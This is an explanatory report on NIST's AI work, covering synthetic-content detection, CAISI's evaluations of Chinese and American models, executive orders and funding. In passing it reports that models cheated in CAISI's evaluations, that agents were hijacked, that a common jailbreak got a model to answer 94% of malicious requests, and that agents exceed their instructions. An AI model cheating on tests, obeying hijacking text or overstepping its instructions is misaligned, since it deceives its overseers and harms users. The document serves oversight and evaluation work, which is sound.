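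Detectors do worse on content from AI models they weren't trained on. Compressing, resizing or paraphrasing content also makes them less accurate. A 2023 study found that detectors were 61% to 70% accurate on images from unfamiliar generators. People aren't a dependable substitute, since a 2024 study found that their judgments of images, audio and video were close to chance.

Even with a much better detector, most flagged images can be genuine. If the platform checks 10,000 images, of which 1% are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones would flag 90 synthetic images and 495 genuine ones.

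| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic images | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 genuine images | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If the detector caught every synthetic image, that share would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to about 65%. Some researchers therefore report what share of synthetic content a detector catches at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.01%.

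For the platform, 15% may be good enough, because its staff would have to look at 585 images instead of 10,000 and would still find most of the fakes. But a university that treated each alarm as proof of cheating would accuse about five innocent students for every guilty one. Even if AI wrote 30% of the essays instead of 1%, about one in nine of the accused would be innocent. False accusations would also fall more heavily on non-native English speakers, whose English text detectors have flagged more often. NIST mentions students who have already faced false accusations.

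### The GenAI challenge

NIST's GenAI program tests detectors against AI systems that try to fool them. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest. Generators received a topic and about 25 news articles, and had to write a summary of up to 250 words that would pass for human work. Detectors saw only the summaries and scored each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Generators had two rounds and detectors had three, so both sides could improve their systems. Of the 172 entities that registered, only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part.

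The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random AI summary a higher score than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The study also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's scores and the truth. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

The detectors' performance varied widely. In the first round, one entry separated GPT-4's summaries from human ones perfectly. Another entry from the same team had an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-3.5, because it gave almost every text a score near zero. In the third round, one detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, which means it almost always rated human summaries as more likely to be AI-generated than that generator's summaries.

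One of the best third-round entries had an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 generator entries, including GPT-4. Its scores suggest that it confidently flagged only one of the 180 human summaries. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 55 of the platform's 9,900 genuine items, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 100 synthetic items. Because the test included only 180 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

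The test set had 1,503 AI summaries and those 180 human ones, but in real use synthetic items are often the minority. With the test set's mix, even the detector that was right in 15% of its alarms on the platform would be right in more than 99%.

Iyer and colleagues found that detectors generally did better in each round and took this as a sign of improvement. But the texts changed between rounds, and five of the 11 detector teams had left by the third, so the weaker teams may have dropped out. One team also supplied 92 of the 161 entries in the last round, so it had a lot of influence on the pooled scores. The researchers assumed that each summary was written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI system, so the results don't show how a detector would treat an essay that a student wrote and then asked an AI model to polish.

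### Later rounds and newer tests

NIST planned a contest on images for 2025. The 2026 text round adds "prompters", who write instructions for the competing AI models, according to NIST's *GenAI* page for that round. Some instructions should produce accurate text, and others misleading text that people will believe. Detectors also have to predict what share of the public would believe each text. NIST wants the misleading examples so that developers can train detectors on them.

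This addresses a weakness of the pilot, where a dull, accurate summary counted as much as a dangerous falsehood. By October 2026, NIST listed the text round and a challenge on image watermarks as under way, with image and audio detection to follow. The only results it listed were still from the 2024 pilot, whose baseline models were old by then.

Other competitions in 2026 test how well these methods hold up. In PAN's *Text Watermarking*, a text forensics contest, teams watermark political speeches. The organizers then attack the marked text and check whether each team's software can still find the watermark. In MediaEval's *Synthetic Images*, teams have to find which part of a picture somebody edited, even though AI has since regenerated the whole picture. The 2026 program of ICIP, an image-processing conference, includes a challenge on watermarks.

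These contests are a better guide than the figures in AI 100-4, which mostly come from studies published between 2022 and 2024. For now, the pilot evidence supports using a detector to choose items for a person to check, but not to decide a case on its own. The evidence doesn't cover watermarks, so a buyer should ask a supplier for results showing how its watermarks hold up against recent attacks.

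### Why NIST chose other topics for its zero drafts

When NIST chose the topics for its zero-draft pilot, it did not select technical measures for synthetic content. It had suggested that work on this topic could cover either common names for the methods or ways to measure and report how well they work. Both would be useful because people use terms such as "content authentication" in different senses, and many studies of text detectors cite the lack of standard tests as a problem.

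NIST hasn't explained this decision beyond its general reasons, which were public input and reducing overlap with existing projects. Overlap is a plausible reason, since C2PA was already seeking to make its specification an ISO standard. It is a weaker reason for leaving out measurement, because a metadata format isn't a method for testing watermarks or detectors. NIST may have thought measurement was too immature, since it wrote in its 2024 plan for international standards that watermarking and detection needed more study.

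### What a common standard could and couldn't fix

A photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a news agency and several platforms before a reader sees it, and any one of them can lose the provenance data. A common standard would make the data easier for all of them to keep and read.

Separate watermarks for each developer also add false positives. If the platform has to run 12 watermark detectors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of genuine images, and their errors are independent, about 5.8% of genuine images will set off at least one detector, which brings back the base-rate problem.

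The most serious objection to signed metadata is privacy. A person who photographs police violence could reveal their name and location without knowing it. C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only if the user agrees, and let the user remove details, but it can't make software companies comply. Covert watermarks that contain personal information are worse, because the user can't see them and they are meant to be hard to remove. A standard can reduce the danger by letting the camera or the publisher sign instead of the photographer, and a mark used only to label content as AI-generated doesn't need to include a name.

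The risk of false accusation is a stronger argument against detectors than against provenance standards, because a signature gives an honest photographer some evidence to show. But people may start to distrust photographers without one. In a study that NIST cites, people trusted even honest content less when a label marked its provenance as incomplete or false than when they saw no provenance information.

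Marking most AI content could also make the unmarked remainder more convincing. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images are synthetic and 900 of those carry a mark. Only 100 of the 9,100 unmarked images are synthetic, or about 1%, compared with 10% of all the images. Viewers would have good reason to trust an unmarked image more than before. But people who want to deceive will choose tools that leave no mark, so those 100 would probably include most of the harmful fakes.

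A standard would therefore help the Courier more than the platform. The newspaper can sign its flood photograph, and a doubtful reader can check the signature, as long as the sites that pass the photograph along keep the data. The platform would still have to look for fakes from people who don't follow the standard. To avoid making those fakes more credible, it could label the photograph "signed by the Brackwater Courier" instead of "real" and tell users that an image without a mark may still be synthetic.

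## How the Center for AI Standards and Innovation changed NIST's role

Through CAISI, NIST now compares Chinese AI models with American ones and publishes the results, whether or not the developers agree. NIST barely did this work before 2025. CAISI also kept most of the AI Safety Institute's work.

### The two mandates

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Reducing the risks of AI models, and telling synthetic content from real | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
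| Industry | Voluntary testing agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements, plus a role as industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Compare American and "adversary" systems, track who adopts foreign ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with allies, partly to create a level playing field for companies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards |

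The institute's aims are those its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. CAISI's aims come from the mandate NIST publishes.

The change in the first row is smaller than it looks. The institute's unfinished guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, already had appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The words "such as" also let CAISI address risks that aren't listed, as it did in October 2026 when it helped write practices for agents that exceed their instructions. CAISI's mandate no longer includes synthetic content, but other NIST staff still work on it.

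The last two rows changed more. The institute worked mainly with developers and allied governments, whereas CAISI also has to report on rivals and argue against other countries' rules. Arguing against rules is unusual work for a measurement laboratory, because no test can settle whether a regulation is "burdensome".

The institute had no power to limit anyone, and its guidance was voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless presented its conversion into CAISI as a release from regulation, promising that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI stayed inside NIST, which told its outside advisory committee in June 2025 that the center would work regularly with the AI programs in the Information Technology Laboratory (NIST, 2025).

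### New tasks and partners

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, sorts the center's tasks into four groups: bringing AI experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the findings with industry and standards bodies. One task is to help set up a clearinghouse through which banks, utilities and similar companies would warn each other about attacks that use AI. The plan only recommends these tasks, so CAISI has no legal duty to carry them out.

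CAISI shares some of its work with outside organizations and other federal agencies. The consortium of outside organizations that had advised the AI Safety Institute continued, and in 2026 became the NIST AI Consortium. CAISI has also signed a cooperative research and development agreement to do joint research with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for studying data without exposing it. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration brings testing into federal purchasing. CAISI's mandate also includes developing evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

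### The tests of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models, the last jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. All the models were open-weight or about to be.

| Chinese model | Published | Main American comparisons | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best American model on almost all benchmarks |
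| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind in hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 (hacking only) | July 2026 | Leading American models for cyber tasks | Well behind, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

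(OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos.)

The first evaluation, of DeepSeek's models, was the broadest. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks and measured security, cost, censorship and adoption as well as ability. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

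Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had more uneven results in CAISI's tests. It solved 40% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. But it scored 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8% and Opus 4 at 82.2%. Its censorship varied by language, with its answers matching about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

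How DeepSeek V4 Pro compared with American models depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On its own set of tests, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.5, the two models scored within three points of each other on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

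Developers can't train on private questions, so leaked answers may explain some of the difference between public and private test scores. PortBench also requires long stretches of independent work, and V4 may simply have been worse at that. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects well against picking tests to suit a conclusion. The eight-month figure still depends on CAISI's choice to give five subject areas equal weight, and a buyer who only needs mathematics would see almost no lag.

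GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, had mixed results on security. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded in the final tests. Attacks that an automated system tailored to each model succeeded more often, though GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits and didn't mention a malicious purpose.

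CAISI seems to have taken some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It ran the model on its own servers, reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the setup, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. NIST has since added GLM-5.3 to its list of CAISI announcements. A two-week delay may help a company fix its own service, but it does little about people who download the weights, because they can remove a model's tendency to refuse.

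### Testing Kimi K3 with Britain

American and British testers had already examined a model together before its release in the AI Safety Institute's time. The Kimi K3 test continued that partnership, and the results came out on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests:

- *ExploitBench* has 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code it liked on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
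- *The Last Ones* is a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through it. An expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 got all the way through the network in one of 10 attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap because it includes the failed attempts. The network had a planted way in and no defenders, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

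The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. A capability lag measured in months doesn't account for this.

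UK AISI also runs its own tests of open-weight models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It uses simulated networks, as well as narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty that each measure a particular skill. CAISI separately assessed GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older.

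### Whether the framing went beyond the evidence

When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is little evidence about foreign AI in general. CAISI itself wrote more cautiously that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk".

The security findings were still a good reason for a company planning to build an email agent in September 2025 to worry about a model that was much easier to hijack. But "12 times more likely" leaves out the underlying rates, and could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. The hijackings also took place in a simulation.

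Later tests weakened some of the general claims. Less than a year after the DeepSeek report, GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's final tests, so poor security wasn't a fixed trait of Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

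The adoption figures are also easy to misread. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the growth started from a low base, and a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 did.

CAISI's mandate specifically mentions backdoors, but CAISI reported none in its key findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2. A model that outsiders can easily hijack is insecure, though that isn't evidence that its developer planted a backdoor.

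CAISI's published results are more balanced than Lutnick's summary of them. The center reported that V4 was cheap and that GLM-5.2 was fairly secure, and neither finding helped the case that American AI dominates. The tables of scores are a more reliable guide to the results than the quotation at the top of the announcement, which is political.

### DualChem

CAISI also gets tests from companies. In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research agreement with the AI Safety Institute. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

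DualChem has 600 questions, chosen by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. It covers ambiguous cases, such as a synthesis method that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly contained requests for help with openly harmful projects. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

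More worryingly, Scale didn't find that models refused more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, as a cautious model should. Models often identified a question as possibly dangerous and answered it anyway, and their assessments of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'.

Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much help a novice could get, but it can only do so indirectly because no novices take part. Measuring that help directly would require a controlled study with people, as in NIST's draft on uplift.

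Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. That makes the scores a more reliable measure of ability, but it also means outsiders can't check the quality of the questions. Scale hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has a commercial interest in this one appearing successful.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary process for models that may be very good at hacking. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

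1. A small group of national security agencies develops classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. These become "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developer of a covered model for access for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can prepare.

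*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline and that an official said talks on the next steps had begun. Developers can decline to take part in the tests.

The benchmarks and the threshold are secret, and the order gives no public definition of a covered model or public criteria for trusted partners. If the NSA decides that a model falls below the threshold, outsiders can't tell how far below it is or whether the test was sound.

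CAISI is mandated to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so it can still publish tests like the one of Kimi K3. It may also help the security agencies design their tests, since its mandate includes coordinating with them on methods. But it doesn't set the threshold used to decide which developers the government asks for early access.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed hacking test could teach attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it or to score just under the threshold. These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the rules for choosing trusted partners. When those rules are secret, a power company that the government turns down can't find out what it lacked.

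Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation's analysis, objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They might catch technical errors, but it would be awkward for them to tell the NSA director that the threshold was wrong.

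The proposal for NIST fits the agency better. NIST normally writes public criteria with comments from companies, and it wouldn't need to reveal the tests.

### A basis in law and a budget

CAISI exists by a Commerce Secretary's decision, so a later secretary could rename it again, change its mission or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center by statute (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

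The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. Obernolte himself called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

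| Amount per year | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's approximate budget in fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | The House bill |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" center |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a center that could do everything in the Action Plan |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

Congress appropriated $10 million of the center's current $15 million budget, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 experts and leave nothing for computing.

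With $26 million, CAISI could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and send a small team to international standards bodies. The larger estimate would also cover closer work with intelligence agencies and more frequent tests. IFP based its figures on interviews with evaluation organizations and on staffing at similar institutes, including Britain's. They are reasonable as a rough guide, but IFP is arguing for more funding. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This figure reflects the size of the American budget more than CAISI's needs, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

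### Whether the testing helps NIST's standards work

The best argument for putting a testing center inside NIST is that people who run tests learn what a testing standard should include, and would probably write a better one than a committee that had never tested a frontier agent. CAISI found models cheating in its own evaluations and used the experience to advise other evaluators. Its work on hijacking produced software that outsiders could reuse, and some of its benchmarks are public.

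This benefit depends on publication. CAISI has used PortBench in at least two evaluations and promised a detailed description of it, but the test is private. The NSA's benchmarks are classified. An SDO can't adopt a method that its members aren't allowed to read. CAISI could partly solve this problem by publishing how it builds and checks a private test while keeping the questions private.

Testing is more likely to displace standards through the budget. The President's request for fiscal 2027 includes $16 million to expand CAISI, for rapid testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP suggests that if Congress doesn't provide enough, NIST's leaders move funds from the account of about $1.1 billion that supports its six laboratories. It points out that CAISI's work now overlaps with the AI work of the Information Technology Laboratory. Some of that overlap may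 well be wasteful, but the laboratory also supplies people for standards committees and writes guidance on ordinary AI systems, and a center focused on national security has little reason to take over that work.

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, while NIST took 16 months to produce its first zero draft. Standards need public comment, unlike test reports, so the difference doesn't show that testing took staff from standards work. But it does give officials who want quick results a reason to put additional money into testing.

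Congress is still interested in the slower work. The CAISI bill would remove the word "standards" from the center's name, but on the day the House committee approved it, the committee also approved bills that would have NIST develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models, support standards on the origin of digital content, and track flaws in AI systems. These subjects are close to the ones NIST offered for its zero drafts.

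## Judging whether NIST's AI work is scientifically independent

Congress pays for NIST's AI work and presidents set many of its tasks, so politics always plays some part in it. Five narrower questions give a better idea of how far anyone can trust the science:

1. *Who chooses the questions?* An elected government can reasonably decide to study chemical weapons first. It is more worrying if officials pick questions that can only embarrass one side.
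2. *Who can block publication,* and does that person have to give reasons?
3. *Are the methods and data open* enough for an outsider to find a mistake?
4. *Are the staff and budget secure?* People who could lose their jobs over a result may soften it without anybody telling them to.
5. *Do unwelcome results appear?* They may be unwelcome to the officials in charge or to the companies that supply the models.

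A cryptography standard shows how much the third question matters. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped to write. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could hold a secret key for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had such a key, and NIST began removing the method in 2014. NIST's outside advisers then told the agency to be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST's internal checks had failed, but outsiders could find the flaw because the text was public.

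### Disputes under the Biden administration

In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about the new AI Safety Institute's plan to pay outside organizations for research. They complained that NIST hadn't explained how it would choose the recipients, and thought AI safety research got too little criticism from outside the field. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, was likely to be one of those organizations. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. NIST said it was considering a competitive process.

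In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department made him head of AI safety that April.

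Christiano was well qualified, so the objection was about which questions he would choose. That is a fair worry about any small institute, where a few people's interests can dominate the agenda. But the institute released its misuse guidance for public comment and made changes that companies had asked for.

The institute also published results unfavorable to its partners. Although it depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, it reported in January 2025 how easily new attacks could hijack an agent built on an Anthropic model. It is harder to say whether it would have published results that embarrassed the White House.

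### Staff and instructions in 2025

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees, after press reports of a plan to cut about 500. Many of those at risk worked on semiconductors, so the cuts weren't aimed specifically at AI researchers. But probationary staff are mostly recent hires, as were nearly all the employees of the 16-month-old institute.

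That month WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's outside partners. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

Ideological bias is legitimate to measure, and partners could still study fairness with their own money. But NIST would no longer ask them to, and that is a loss. NIST's 2019 finding of racial differences in face recognition errors came from a question about fairness, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the work is called fairness research.

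The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. One of the framework's 19 categories covers workforce diversity and recommends that people of different backgrounds and disciplines take part in decisions about risk. Deleting it would mostly be a policy choice about staffing.

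Misinformation is different, because a laboratory can test whether a model repeats falsehoods. The same plan asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and CAISI did so. The administration was therefore willing to have NIST measure political falsehoods, at least in Chinese models.

### Who runs CAISI

CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

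NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been the center's acting director since Fall left. A scientist is still in charge, but he also has to run all of NIST, which leaves him less time to defend a small center.

In October the White House reportedly became more involved in overseeing CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. Two former officials told the AP of a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

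Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree on the direction. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. President Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy that month, so CAISI's staff may have several superiors with different priorities.

CAISI's budget gives it little protection because part of the money is a temporary loan. ABC News reports that the center's yearly allocation from Congress is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

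### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

Hsiao (2026), citing another outlet's anonymous sources, wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that in June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Eight days earlier, Trump had signed the order that gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies.

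CAISI nevertheless published evaluations of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Either the instruction didn't cover Chinese models or officials made exceptions. If CAISI could publish these results because the models were Chinese, that would be a serious problem for its independence, because publication would depend on which country a model came from.

The AP's 8 November report that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" was too broad, because the center published some research that autumn.

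| Publication | Date | What it says about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten practices for AI incidents | October | CAISI helped write it before the story appeared, but it is guidance, not test results |
| DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | October | Contains test results, but Scale AI produced them under an agreement with CAISI |
| Report on the May incident workshop | 2 November | Came from NIST's cybersecurity program, so it says little about CAISI |
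| Draft on measuring uplift | 24 November | CAISI's own work on methods, released after the story and without a test of any model |

The fourth item, which NIST opened to public comment, shows that CAISI could still publish research on methods. NIST had also added an entry on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, to CAISI's announcements after the model's August debut.

The same ABC News story makes a narrower claim that is better supported. It says Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The missing reports are probably those on American models. In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The five model evaluations CAISI published up to July 2026 were all of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison.

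CAISI has still found problems in American products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. The public learned of the flaws only after OpenAI had fixed them, and with the company's cooperation.

Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. Suppose a laboratory tests ten Chinese and ten American models and finds that four in each group are easy to hijack. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers learn of four insecure models, all Chinese, and no outsider can detect the problem by checking the reports.

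The published reports include some results that were awkward for the administration, such as DeepSeek V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is decent evidence that CAISI's scientists report what they find when they are allowed to publish.

### The order on "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which made "super intelligence" (SI) the government's term for AI. The order is a useful test case for NIST's independence because terminology is part of NIST's job, and its scientists had no visible part in choosing this term.

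Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order cites no other consultation. The heads or senior executives of six technology companies also signed the order, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests.

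Giella reports that the White House justifies the change by saying today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. That is true of the best models, but the order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. An ordinary spam filter meets that definition. NIH, the government's medical research agency, copied the legal text and replaced "Artificial" with "[Super]".

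Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" is about help from today's models, but a newcomer could easily think it concerns hypothetical superhuman ones. NIST will also need a different term if it ever writes about superhuman models.

| Where the term appears | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
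| New NIST documents | "SI" in titles, and a new series, SP 2400 |
| NIST's centers and projects | New names, such as CAISSI for CAISI |
| Documents NIST had already issued | No change, so the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its name |
| Federal statutes | Still "artificial intelligence" unless Congress amends them |
| Existing regulations, contracts and grants | No change |
| State law | No effect, and California has told its agencies to keep using "AI" |
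| International standards | No effect |

NIST edited its main web page on AI the day after the executive order, and its *Super intelligence* (2017) now has the new title above the original publication date. The law firm Wiley reports in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that NIST also posted a statement that it was updating its communications.

Some of the changes are retroactive. NIST titled its report on the May workshop *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, although the workshop took place more than four months before the order. Anyone searching for the earlier material will have to try both terms. The State Department was more careful with its records. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department's instructions preserve legal language and historical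 documents.

The order also says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). This is an odd instruction for a standards agency, because federal law tells agencies to prefer consensus standards, including those on terminology. ISO and IEC have already agreed on the term "artificial intelligence", which is also in the name of the committee where NIST's staff work. NIST will presumably have to use it in any draft it wants that committee to adopt, whatever term it uses domestically.

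The practical problem for companies, Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, is that two terms may refer to the same systems. A supplier could find "SI" in a federal tender and "AI" in the underlying law. The simplest precaution is to give both terms the same definition in the contract.

That definition may also change. Kratsios had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI. In early December, Giella still cited the definition in the old statute. A definition limited to the most advanced models would fit the name better, but it could exclude ordinary systems from laws that now cover them, including those that authorize NIST's work on AI standards.

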